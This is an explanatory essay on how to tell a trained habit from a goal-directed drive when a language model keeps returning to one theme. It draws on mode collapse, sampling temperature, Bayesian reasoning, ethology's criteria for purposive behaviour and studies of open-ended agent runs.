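# Telling a Trained Habit from a Drive When a Language Model Keeps Returning to One Theme

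## Model outputs, training and the idea of a drive

Language models, which are computer programs that continue text, often return to one subject across unrelated conversations. Suppose a company gives its model some free time at the end of each day, and the model writes about the sea in every session. One evening it writes a poem on tides, the next a lighthouse keeper's diary, and then a short essay on whaling ports. An observer reads forty of these pieces and concludes that the model wants to write about the sea. The observer may be right, but training can also make a model so likely to write about the sea that it does so every time, even if nothing in the model aims at that subject.

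### How a model produces a response

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A one-page response is a sample produced by several hundred such draws, so an observer who reads one poem about the sea can learn very little about how likely a poem about a forest was.

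Whoever runs the model can sharpen or flatten the probabilities before each draw with a setting, the temperature. The model first gives every token a raw score. The software divides the scores by the temperature T and only then converts them into probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to one. Suppose that a story has reached the words "She walked toward the" and that only three words can follow:

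| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sea | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| forest | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| kitchen | 2% | 10% | 19% |

In *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues printed samples that a small model of news text produced at four temperatures. At 2.0 the samples were ungrammatical. At 1.0 the sentences were grammatical but rambling, and at 0.7 they read like ordinary news agency copy. At 0 the model produced the same sentence every time, about a company's shares rising 1.5 percent. Someone who saw only the samples at 0 might have thought the model was fixated on the stock market.

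A model's output can vary slightly even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that a Qwen model gave 80 different answers when it was prompted 1,000 times at temperature zero with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 put Feynman's birth in Queens and 8 in New York City. The variation came from the server's load. The number of requests the server handles together changes the order in which the chips add up rounded numbers, and this was enough to change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranked first.

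Anyone who reports that a model keeps doing something should also report the sampling temperature. Outsiders cannot vary it on many current models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to leave the setting out. Anthropic says that any value other than the default returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Moonshot AI lists temperature as not modifiable on Kimi K2.6. An observer of such a model can only draw many samples at the provider's setting.

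### Training in stages

Training sets the probabilities. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, through the model and adjust it to predict each next token better. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of document in almost any manner. It is not much use as an assistant, because it is as likely to follow a question with more questions as with an answer.

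Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good responses. Preference training comes next. People or other models compare pairs of responses, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred response more probable. In one well-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict the human ratings, and its predictions serve as a reward for the first. Developers may also reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. The reward usually scores each response by itself, with no credit for variety across responses.

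Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of variety across the training stages of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage. They drew 16 responses to each prompt, over 15 kinds of task, and measured how far apart the responses were in meaning. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked examples written by two other models, and this supervised stage removed 62 percent of the base model's variety. Preference training removed another 4 percent, and reward training restored about 4 percent. The Instruct version learned from a broader mix of sources and lost 38 percent at the supervised stage, 23 percent in preference training and 5 percent in reward training. Both versions ended up with a little over a third of the base model's variety. Models that went straight from pretraining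 to reward training kept 93 percent.

The comparison is imperfect because Instruct began its supervised stage from a copy of Think whose outputs had already narrowed. Some of the lost variety also consisted of wrong answers, which were not worth keeping. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 38 percent of the loss remained on a set of programming problems and 83 percent on a test of following formatting instructions.

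### Output entropy

"Narrow" and "varied" need a number. Output entropy measures, in bits, how widely a model's responses spread over the possibilities. If the possible topics have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose the model with free time could write about ten topics. If all ten are equally likely, H = log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. If it writes about the sea 90 percent of the time and splits the rest equally among the other nine topics, H falls to about 0.79 bits, less than the 1 bit for two equally likely topics. If it always writes about the sea, H is zero.

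Forty pieces about the sea can differ in nearly every sentence, so their entropy would be high if measured over words but close to zero if measured over topics. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had models write stories that open with "Once upon a time". Another model tagged each story with a single word for its location, its genre, its main character's name and each of five other attributes, and they computed the entropy of the tags. In two model families, with sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger base models told more varied stories than the smaller ones. After post-training, the larger models usually told less varied ones. Asking for several different stories at once raised the entropy, but never to the base model's level.

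Karouzos and colleagues also found that wording became more varied while content became less so. On a set of creative writing prompts, their index of vocabulary variety rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while the distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Sixteen stories from the base model amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, and sixteen from the finished model to about 2.6. A judging model picked the finished model's stories over the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. A developer who looks at stories one at a time would see the improvement in quality but not the loss of variety.

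### Mode collapse

A language model has mode collapse when its responses concentrate on a few options even though many others would be acceptable. A model that always answers "4" to "what is 2 + 2?" has not collapsed, because the question has only one correct answer.

The term "mode collapse" came from work on image generators called generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN pairs a generator, which makes images from random numbers, with a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. In statistics, a mode is a peak in a distribution, and *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that the name refers to a generator that covers only some of the peaks in the data. According to Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, as when a generator makes many images with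 the same color scheme or several views of one dog. By 2018, Caccia and colleagues were applying the term to GANs that generate text and, in passing, to an ordinary language model at a temperature below 0.5.

The term "mode collapse" caught on for large language models with *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post by a researcher who writes as janus, published by the AI safety company Conjecture on 8 November 2022. *Mysteries of mode collapse* examined text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that had been through post-training. When asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, the model gave nearly the same reply every time, saying that there is no one answer, and it often assigned a single token a probability above 99 percent. When janus overwrote part of the reply and let the model continue, it usually returned to the same closing thought. Janus used the word "attractor" to describe this pull. When asked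 for a random number between 0 and 100, the model favored 97, while the older model davinci spread its guesses fairly evenly.

Raising the temperature did not help. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent before it had moved far from the stock answer. This is less surprising given how temperature changes token probabilities. If one token has a probability of 99 percent and its only rival has 1 percent, the first still has about 96 percent at a temperature of 1.4. A real model also has tens of thousands of nonsense tokens whose probabilities rise along with the sensible rival's.

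The title of janus's post *Mysteries of mode collapse* originally ended in "due to RLHF". janus removed those words and added a correction and an apology at the top after learning from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on the model, text-davinci-002. According to commenters on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI later said it had trained the model by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on highly rated samples from other models. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account. Some of those other models may have been trained with RLHF, so it could still have contributed indirectly. But the most famous example of mode collapse in a language model came directly from imitation, with no reward involved at that step.

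The next model, text-davinci-003, did have RLHF. Another Conjecture researcher tried the random number prompt on it for *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (March 2023) and found no fixation on 97. Across four such prompts, the base model did not show consistently higher entropy. One commenter objected that these graphs measured the wrong thing, citing a story in janus's post that came from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI had once trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever opening it was given. The commenter argued that such a model might look as unpredictable as any other word by word, because the collapse is in where its stories go. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) examined 4,374 whole stories from three OpenAI models and found that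 successive versions of GPT-3 were less and less able to write as different kinds of author.

### Drives and fixed defaults

janus also remarked that text-davinci-002's behavior, in its collapsed moments, "resembles that of a coherent goal-directed agent", and admitted to not knowing what to make of it. The sea observer has noticed the same resemblance and drawn a conclusion from it. To judge that conclusion one needs to be fairly exact about what a drive is.

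A drive is a standing internal state that makes a system pursue an end and change its means as circumstances change. "The model wants to write about the sea" is vague about the end. The end might be to get readers thinking about the sea, in which case poems are one means and a well-placed remark in a conversation about holidays would be another. Or it might be only that text about the sea should exist. These are different drives and would lead to different behavior.

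A fixed default is a tendency to respond in a way that training has made highly probable and that serves no goal the model is pursuing. If the sea is a fixed default, the model simply tends to write about it when a prompt leaves the subject open, much as 97 came up when janus asked for a number. The wording can vary a good deal from one session to the next.

Training can produce either a habit or a drive, so showing that the sea theme came from training doesn't show which it is. The two differ in whether the behavior depends on a goal. Neither word implies anything about feeling or consciousness. A chess program has a drive in roughly this sense, because it pursues checkmate and changes its plan with every move its opponent makes, but nobody has to suppose that it minds losing. Finding that a theme is a fixed default would also leave the question of feeling open.

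Real cases can be hard to classify. The wedding model usually got to a wedding party through a plausible plot development. At least once, though, it abandoned the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party. janus took this as a possible sign of goal-seeking and predicted that it would happen more often when the opening offered no short, natural way to a wedding. A more mundane possible explanation is that section breaks are common in fiction and a wedding was this model's most probable way to start a new story. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never looked into it.

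## Why a theme repeated everywhere does not show a drive

The observer who read forty pieces about the sea could defend the conclusion like this:

1. If the model had a drive to write about the sea, it would write about the sea in every setting.
2. The model does write about the sea in every setting.
3. So the model has a drive to write about the sea.

We would expect invariance, meaning the same behavior across prompts, framings and settings, from a fixed default as well as from a drive. We therefore can't deduce a drive from invariance, just as we can't deduce from a wet street that it rained, because a street-cleaning truck may have wet it.

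The observer probably means that a drive is the best explanation of the forty pieces, not that the pieces strictly prove one. That is a reasonable way to argue, but it requires showing that a drive explains the pieces better than the alternatives do, and the argument includes no alternatives.

The first premise is doubtful too, because people with strong desires often go years without visibly acting on them. In *Psychology* (1912), the psychologist William McDougall describes a man who loves his native land but takes a job in a distant country to earn a living. He does the work faithfully, though his main purpose throughout is to save enough to go home. Someone who saw him only at work would not guess this. A model with a drive to get readers thinking about the sea might likewise avoid mentioning it to a reader who was tired of the subject. So a theme that recurs constantly, even where it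 defeats its supposed purpose, fits a drive slightly less well than the first premise suggests.

### How far repetition should move the odds

Bayes's rule puts a number on the problem. Let E be the observation that all forty pieces are about the sea, D the hypothesis that a drive produced them, and F the hypothesis that a fixed default did. Then

P(D | E) / P(F | E) = [P(E | D) / P(E | F)] × [P(D) / P(F)]

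The last factor is the odds of a drive against a fixed default before anyone reads the pieces. The bracketed factor before it is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observation is under each hypothesis. Their product is the odds after reading the pieces.

Suppose the observer starts out 10 percent confident that the model has a drive and 90 percent confident that it has a fixed default. Suppose also that the probability of all forty pieces being about the sea is 0.9 under a drive and 0.8 under a fixed default. These figures are invented for illustration. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so the odds of a drive rise from 1:9 to 1:8, and its probability rises from 10 percent to about 11 percent.

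Reading another forty pieces would hardly help to tell a habit from a drive. After the first forty, the next one will almost certainly be about the sea under either hypothesis, so each further piece has a likelihood ratio close to one.

I think the repetition feels like strong evidence of a drive because it is strong evidence that the model has some particular tendency, whether or not that tendency is a drive.

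If ten subjects were equally likely each evening, forty sea pieces in a row would have a probability of one in 10⁴⁰. Suppose the observer had initially assigned a probability of 10 percent to a drive, 40 percent to a fixed default and 50 percent to no tendency. The forty pieces all but rule out no tendency, leaving about 22 percent for a drive and 78 percent for a fixed default. The probability of a drive has more than doubled, which may be what impresses the observer, but a fixed default is still about three and a half times as likely.

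The result depends heavily on the 0.8. If a small change of prompt usually dislodged fixed defaults, a fixed default would be an unlikely explanation for a theme that survived forty different settings. With 0.05 in place of 0.8, the probability of a drive would rise from 10 percent to 67 percent. But in the two cases known so far, text-davinci-002's stock reply and the wedding model's endings, the defaults were hard to dislodge. Those are only two models, and some defaults are surely more fragile. But the sea observer hasn't varied the setting much, since all forty pieces came from the same free time at the end of the day.

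### Varied means to a constant end

Psychologists had to separate purpose from mechanism in animals long before language models existed. William James gave the best-known criterion in 1890, in *The Principles of Psychology*. He proposed that something acts with purpose if it keeps the same end and changes its path when blocked. Iron filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever without passing around its sides. Their path is fixed, so whether they reach the magnet depends on accidents. Romeo moves toward Juliet in as straight a line as the filings, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way, and he can keep changing his path indefinitely.

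James made the same comparison between air bubbles and a frog at the bottom of a pail of water. Both rise, but if an upside-down jar full of water covers them, the bubbles stay trapped at the top of the jar, while the frog explores, swims back down and comes out around the rim.

Romeo moves toward Juliet just as iron filings move toward a magnet, until a wall blocks him and a card blocks them. An experimenter could repeat the trial without obstacles a thousand times and still not learn which of them has a goal. The observer who watched the model return to the sea in forty trials also used no obstacles, so those trials can't show whether the model has a drive.

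James treated choosing means to an end as the mark of a mind, and some physiologists of the time applied this test to animals with no brain. If an experimenter puts acid on a headless frog's right knee, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog often wipes with the left foot instead. Pflüger and Lewes argued that the frog's spinal cord was acting for a purpose. They said a mere mechanism could not switch feet this way, just as a shotgun's right trigger does not fire the left barrel when the right one is empty.

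James reported this argument without settling whether it was sound, and in the next chapter he conceded that reflexes are useful too. When a cinder gets in the eye, the lids close and tears flow, just as someone trying to remove it would want. An observer who could judge only by how well the act served its purpose might be unable to tell a reflex from a voluntary movement.

The frog example also shows a loophole in the criterion. The frog's nervous system could contain a second reflex, for the left foot, that starts whenever the irritation continues. Two fixed responses firing in order would look like a change of plan, so one change of means is modest evidence. A series of different detours, including some around obstacles the animal has never met, would be much harder to explain by a stock of ready-made responses.

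McDougall required persistence as well as variation. A billiard ball moves when pushed and continues until it loses momentum or hits a cushion. A guinea pig taken from its hole and set down on the grass runs back. If a hand pushes it another way, it turns around, and if something blocks it, it tries to get past, until it is home or exhausted. McDougall thought that only achieving the end could relieve the inner unrest behind such striving. The sea pieces have no obvious stopping point like the guinea pig's home, although a drive to produce ever more writing about the sea might not have one either.

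McDougall then extended the idea to trees. *Psychology* observes that if the leading shoot of a larch sapling is cut off, the uppermost branch slowly turns upward to replace it. The tree restores its usual form by an unusual route, so on this account its growth resembles purposive behavior, though many readers will want a criterion that excludes trees.

Edward Tolman, an American psychologist who studied rats in mazes, defined purpose by persistence and docility in the 1932 book *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men*. In *Instinct and Purpose*, Tolman had expressed interest in "how purpose works rather than in how it feels". "Docility" here means teachability. An animal that fails tries other responses and comes to favor the ones that get it to its goal more efficiently. A larch may keep replacing lost leading shoots, but it presumably doesn't get better at it with repetition.

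Docility is harder to look for in a language model because the model's internal settings usually stay the same from one conversation to the next. The model has to learn how to reach an end within a conversation or from notes on earlier ones. Without such notes, it could pursue an end skillfully and still repeat the same failed first attempt in every conversation.

### The greylag goose

Konrad Lorenz, a founder of ethology, the biological study of animal behavior, thought psychologists like McDougall saw purpose in far too much behavior. As Brigandt (2004) explains in *The Instinct Concept of the Early Konrad Lorenz*, Lorenz broke behavior into small inherited movements, each with its own trigger. When a bird sees nesting material, it grasps it, which triggers the bird to work the material into the nest. The bird is then ready to respond to the next piece. It builds a nest without picturing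 one or understanding what its actions are for.

Lorenz also pointed to vacuum activities, in which an animal performs a movement without the thing that normally sets it off. A bird may go through the motions of catching an insect when there is no insect, so the usual goal can't explain the movement on that occasion.

The most famous case comes from Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen's *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938). When a goose sees an egg beside her nest, she stretches out her neck, puts her beak over the egg and rolls it slowly back, moving her beak from side to side to keep it from slipping away. *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context* recounts that if someone quickly pulls the egg out from under her beak, she continues the seemingly sensible rolling movement all the way to the nest, then goes through the motion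 of tucking an egg under herself.

While the egg was there, the goose's movement brought it back to the nest and seemed meant to do so. Removing the egg showed that the goose, once it had started the movement, would continue even when this achieved nothing. A model that kept writing lighthouse diaries after they had stopped serving any purpose would resemble the goose in this respect.

Each roll may continue blindly once it starts, but the goose keeps retrieving the egg while it is in the wrong place. Intropsych's *Konrad Lorenz* quotes a 1973 book by Bermant and Alcock, which describes what she does when the egg rolls away by itself. She returns to the nest, sees the egg still outside, and repeats the whole retrieval. She shows McDougall's persistence but not the variation, since she uses the same method every time. Lorenz could reply that the sight of the egg simply triggers the movement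 again.

According to Brigandt, Lorenz held that a sequence of behavior could contain inflexible inherited parts alongside learned and flexible ones. The same could be true of a language model. It might open every piece with waves breaking on a shore out of habit, but flexibly pursue some end in the rest of the text. Or it might invent new plots around a fixed subject that serves no end. Anyone who calls a behavior fixed or flexible should therefore specify which part of it they mean.

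### The digger wasp

The other stock example of mindless behavior has held up less well. In the usual version, a female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* drags a paralyzed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect the burrow, and comes out to pull the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. Once, an experimenter moved the cricket forty times, and she never pulled it straight in. The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story in 1963. Douglas Hofstadter later coined the word "sphexish" for behavior that seems intelligent but is mechanical, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the example repeatedly over thirty years.

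Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre gave up after forty trials with one wasp, but wasps of the same species in another colony began dragging the cricket straight in after two or three trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test and also saw a wasp change her routine. Wooldridge's probable source, a 1931 book, described both Fabre's forty trials and the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph, but Wooldridge included only the forty trials.

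Baerends, Teschner and Brockmann later ran the test more carefully on several species, with results that Keijzer collected:

| Experimenter | What the wasps did |
|---|---|
| Fabre, first colony | One wasp repeated the visit forty times |
| Fabre, second colony | Wasps dragged the prey straight in, some after two or three trials |
| The Peckhams | One wasp, tested on several days, stopped after seven repeats at most |
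| Baerends | Wasps repeated the visit up to twenty times, then stopped |
| Teschner, *Ammophila sabulosa* | Wasps stopped after three or four repeats at most |
| Brockmann, 31 wasps | 12 repeated the visit all fifteen times, 10 broke the loop, 5 gave up looking for the prey, 4 did not finish for other reasons |

The test sometimes produces long repetition, but how long depends on the species, the colony and the individual. An experimenter who stopped after three trials would have concluded that nearly all of these wasps behave mechanically.

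The repeated visit may also have a purpose. Teschner noticed that some wasps turn around inside the burrow, so they have to go in to get into position to pull the prey. Brockmann thought that returning the prey to its proper place and going in again was almost certainly an adaptation, because prey can get stuck when a wasp drags it in backward. An experimenter can therefore mistake a useful step for a malfunction. But its usefulness doesn't establish a drive, because the routine could have evolved in a wasp that has no notion of what it is for.

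One of Teschner's wasps, number 91, came close to doing what Romeo did. Her burrow was on a steep slope, and her caterpillar kept sliding away before she could turn around and grab it. After six failures she took hold of the caterpillar by the middle, dragged it above the entrance, braked it with her legs while she turned, and pulled it in. Though this is a single observation, it is better evidence of whether an animal is pursuing an end than forty uneventful retrievals would be.

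Keijzer offered two guesses at why the simpler story survived. It suits both people who think human minds are fundamentally different from mechanisms and people who think human minds are mechanisms too. It also puts the wasp under the experimenter's complete control. In a 2003 study, Barrett and Johnson found that people stopped seeing moving shapes as alive once they could start the movement themselves. If the same thing happens with language models, researchers may be too quick to dismiss a drive when they can summon a stock reply at will, and too quick to see one when they only watch the model during its free time.

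### What each hypothesis predicts

The goose and the wasps suggest a better claim than the observer's first premise. Something with a drive should change its means to reach the same end, while something with a fixed default should produce the same output whatever that output achieves.

Suppose the sea model has a drive to get readers thinking about the sea. If it learned that nobody reads its evening pieces but thousands of people read its holiday recommendations, it should start bringing the sea into the recommendations. If the sea were only a fixed default, the model would keep writing lighthouse diaries in its evening pieces. Its holiday recommendations might mention the coast occasionally, but no more often than before. The most direct way to tell a drive from a default is to block the usual route and watch whether the model takes another.

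The prediction is less sharp when the supposed end is the output itself. If the model has a drive only for text about the sea to exist, every piece it writes about the sea achieves that end, so a habit and a drive both predict the same forty pieces. Their predictions differ only when the model can't write such a piece in the usual way. A drive might then lead it to leave a request for someone else to write one.

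Failing to find another route is weaker evidence about a drive than finding one. James's frog might run out of breath before it found the rim of the jar, even though it was trying to reach the air. A model may also lack the skill to get around an obstacle, or may not notice the obstacle. Before treating failure as evidence against a drive, the observer would need to know that the model can find the detour when asked to.

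"Drive" has also had another meaning in the study of animals. Lorenz thought that each behavior had its own store of energy, which built up while the animal went without performing it and eventually spilled over. *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough* reports that biologists have largely discarded the idea that such urges lie behind most behavior, although some behaviors do rebound. Chickens deprived of dust-bathing, for instance, make up for it when they get the chance. A surge of writing about the sea after a week of tax questions would not by itself show a drive in the sense used here, because an urge can build up for a rigid movement as easily as for a flexible one.

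### Whether a strong enough tendency is already a preference

Some philosophers would reject the contrast between a drive and a robust tendency. On a dispositional view, to prefer something is to be disposed to choose it, and once that disposition is robust enough, there is nothing further to discover. If a woman has ordered tea instead of coffee every morning for thirty years, at home and abroad, we say she prefers tea. We don't ask for proof of a standing internal state or require her to overcome obstacles to get it, even though she may have simply picked up the habit from her parents. If a model chooses the sea as a theme just as reliably, it seems unfair to demand more of the model than of her.

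This is a serious objection. The view behind it ties the word "preference" to something anyone can observe, requires no theory of what goes on inside a model, and predicts tomorrow's evening piece extremely well. An editor who wants to know whether the model can supply a varied story collection may need only that prediction. Tolman was similarly interested in how purpose works rather than how it feels, and Brigandt notes that some of the older psychologists used goals only to classify behavior, without treating them as its causes.

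But people expect someone who prefers tea to do more than order it. They expect her to drink it, and if the café has run out, to try the one next door or at least be a little disappointed. If she is going somewhere without tea, she may pack some. If she ordered a cup every morning and always left it untouched, most people would start to call the order a habit. Her thirty years of orders are persuasive because everyone already assumes that these other tendencies come with them in human beings, but nobody has justified that assumption for a language model.

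So the disagreement is over which dispositions count as a preference. If a tendency to produce the theme is enough, then iron filings prefer magnets and text-davinci-002 preferred the number 97. That usage is consistent, but calling something a preference no longer lets us predict what will happen when the usual behavior stops working or someone blocks it. If a preference also requires a tendency to find other means, then the dispositional view includes James's criterion, and the forty sea pieces are evidence only of the tendency to produce the theme.

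The word "prefers" can mislead when someone accepts it by a loose standard and then draws a conclusion that requires a stricter one. A hospital that uses the sea model to write patient leaflets might hear that the model "prefers" the sea and worry that it will mention the sea in advice about insulin. The evening pieces give the hospital little reason to expect that, and it would learn much more by reading some of the leaflets.

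## Measuring how often a theme recurs and under what conditions

The hospital that wants the sea model to write patient leaflets needs to know how often the sea turns up in leaflets. Counting in each setting often leaves less to explain, because a theme that seemed to be everywhere may appear only when the prompt is open-ended, or only late in long conversations. The count also gives a baseline rate, which is needed to tell whether a later experiment changed anything.

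### Deciding what counts as the theme

An observer should write down what counts as a piece about the sea before drawing any samples. Someone who already suspects a fixation on the sea will be tempted to count a lighthouse keeper's diary that may really be about loneliness, or an essay on whaling ports that may be economic history. A workable rule might count a piece only if the sea is its setting or main subject, and give passing mentions a separate label. Labeling other features also helps, because the model's actual theme might be solitude, with the sea as its usual setting.

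Two people should then label the pieces separately, without knowing which model or prompt produced them. Their raw rate of agreement can mislead when nearly every piece gets the same label. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two people each label 90 percent of the pieces as sea pieces, and their labels match on 90 percent of all the pieces. Random labeling in those proportions would produce matches on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, so the labeling rule probably needs rewriting.

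### Prompts, languages and the number of runs

The wording of a prompt can affect a model's answers. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes an experiment that gave models a questionnaire about autonomy, purpose in life and other parts of well-being, using different prompts with the same meaning. The models' answers were generally inconsistent across these prompts, although the differences were not purely random.

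The observer studying the sea theme should therefore try several different prompts that leave the subject open, some that narrow it ("write a story set in a city") and some ordinary tasks, such as writing a leaflet on storing insulin. The observer should calculate a separate rate for each kind of prompt. If the sea appears in 95 percent of the open-subject pieces, 20 percent of the city stories and none of the leaflets, an average over all three would be useless to the hospital.

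Changing the language is another useful check. If the sea dominates in English but not in Finnish or Swahili, the theme probably depends on particular English phrases. If it dominates in all three, it probably depends on something more general, though a habit learned in one language may carry over to others.

The number of runs limits how precise these rates can be. If a theme appears in a share p of n independent runs, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a theme that appears in half the runs, that is about 7 percentage points with 200 runs and about 23 points with 18. Perfect scores in tiny samples are especially easy to overinterpret, since a model that produces a theme only 40 percent of the time still has a 6 percent chance of producing it in three runs out of three.

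The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If the sea model reads its old pieces each evening before writing a new one, the first piece may have led it to write about the sea in the other thirty-nine. The forty pieces would then be closer to one observation than to forty.

### The effect of a low temperature

Most observers should sample at the temperature people ordinarily use, because a low one can make a mild leaning look like a fixed rule. Suppose that a model with free time would choose a project 50 percent of the time, an experiment 30 percent and an essay 20 percent. At a temperature of 0.2, the software in effect raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales:

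| Choice | T = 1 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 50% | 92% |
| Experiment | 30% | 7% |
| Essay | 20% | 1% |

At temperature 1, three runs would all produce the same choice about 16 percent of the time, compared with about 78 percent at temperature 0.2. These figures are exact only if a single token settles the choice, because the software applies temperature to each token, not to whole plans. A plan that develops over several sentences could behave differently.

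### Comparing with the base model and with other models

If the base model writes about the sea as often as the finished model does, post-training probably didn't create the theme. Since a base model may not follow instructions, the observer can write the beginning of a suitable document for it to continue. *what is the base model simulation of human ai assistant* describes an experiment that gave the DeepSeek v3.1 base model a line introducing a conversation between a human and an AI assistant, let it write both parts, and collected 50 completions for each of three imagined assistants, Claude-5, GPT-5 and Grok-5. The observer could do the same with a line introducing an AI's free-time writing.

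Companies often keep the base versions of their strongest models private, so researchers can only compare those models with other finished models. If models from several companies share a theme, that suggests it came from shared training data, since the companies train on much of the same web text and some also train on text written by other companies' models. A theme that appears in only one company's models suggests that company's post-training as the source. The comparison only works if every model gets the same prompts, and even then a theme they all share may come from the prompts themselves.

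A theme that appears in models from four companies is poor evidence of anything special about the model where the observer first noticed it, though shared training data could in principle give several models the same drive.

### Agents with no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models from four companies a memory, a way to message a human operator, and no task. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. At the end of every cycle the software passed the model's closing note back to it, so each run built on itself and counts as one observation, not ten. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

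| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on its own thinking | Wrote philosophy about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The runs could look very purposeful. In one, o3 started with ant colonies, came up with a "negative pheromone" that would mark bad routes, and turned it into an algorithm. It then worked out a small case mathematically, wrote a simulation it could not run, and found four bugs by tracing through the code. It stuck to one line of work for ten cycles and, unlike the greylag goose, changed its methods as the work required.

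The project's aim may have come from the prompt, though. The prompt described every model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration", and o3's first stated objective was to "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration." Similarly, when Gemini asked the operator about its purpose in one run, the operator replied that the aim was to see "what emerges when an agent has freedom". Gemini then chose emergence as its first topic.

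The prompt also told the models that they existed in cycles, kept memories from one cycle to the next and wrote private notes to themselves. Such a description strongly encourages a model to write about identity and memory. To find out how much of the philosophy came from this description, someone would have to repeat the runs with a plainer one.

Szeider set the temperatures between 0 and 0.2. The three models that showed the same pattern in every run were GPT-5 at 0, o3 at 0.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.2. Their consistency may be due as much to these settings as to the models. But Grok 4 also ran at 0 and produced all three patterns, so a low temperature did not guarantee consistent behavior. Small differences early in a run, or in the operator's replies, can change the course of a long run.

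The categories are a further weakness, because Szeider drew them from the same 18 runs that the table sorts. Szeider put one Grok run, which built a system for simulating emotions, under projects despite seeing philosophical undertones in it. Someone else might have put it in another column.

Having a model do the labeling would not necessarily have helped. Szeider also had all six models rate every run on a ten-point scale for how much experience the agent seemed to have. Their scores for one Gemini run ranged from 1 to 9, and the correlation between raters was only 0.23. Inner experience is much harder to rate than a topic, but anyone who relies on a judging model should still check its labels against a person's.

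The models probably do differ. Every model received the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain why OpenAI's two models built things in all six of their runs while Claude Opus 4.1 philosophized in all three of its runs. Szeider attributes the patterns to training on human text, not to self-awareness, and proposes longer runs and tests on open models.

### Models in conversation with themselves

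Observers have found even more striking repetition when two copies of a model talk to each other. These conversations often end in an attractor state, a pattern that long open-ended conversations settle into from many different starting points. In May 2025 Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" attractor state in Claude Opus 4. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Kyle Fish of Anthropic recalls setting up many open-ended conversations between copies of Claude, using software to categorize them, and being struck that the spiritual talk appeared in unrelated experiments.

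Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, compares several generations of Claude. Anthropic ran 200 conversations per model, each 30 turns long, and opened them with different versions of the sentence "You may act freely in this open-ended context". These are some of the results:

| Model | Most common topic | A frequent ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness (72%) | — |
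| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | — |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | — | Single emoji (66%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The exchange as a performance (46%) | Single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Circular talk about failing to end (55%) |

Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, Mythos Preview averaged 37, and Opus 4.5 averaged only 0.2. The bliss ending stopped appearing with the 4.5 generation.

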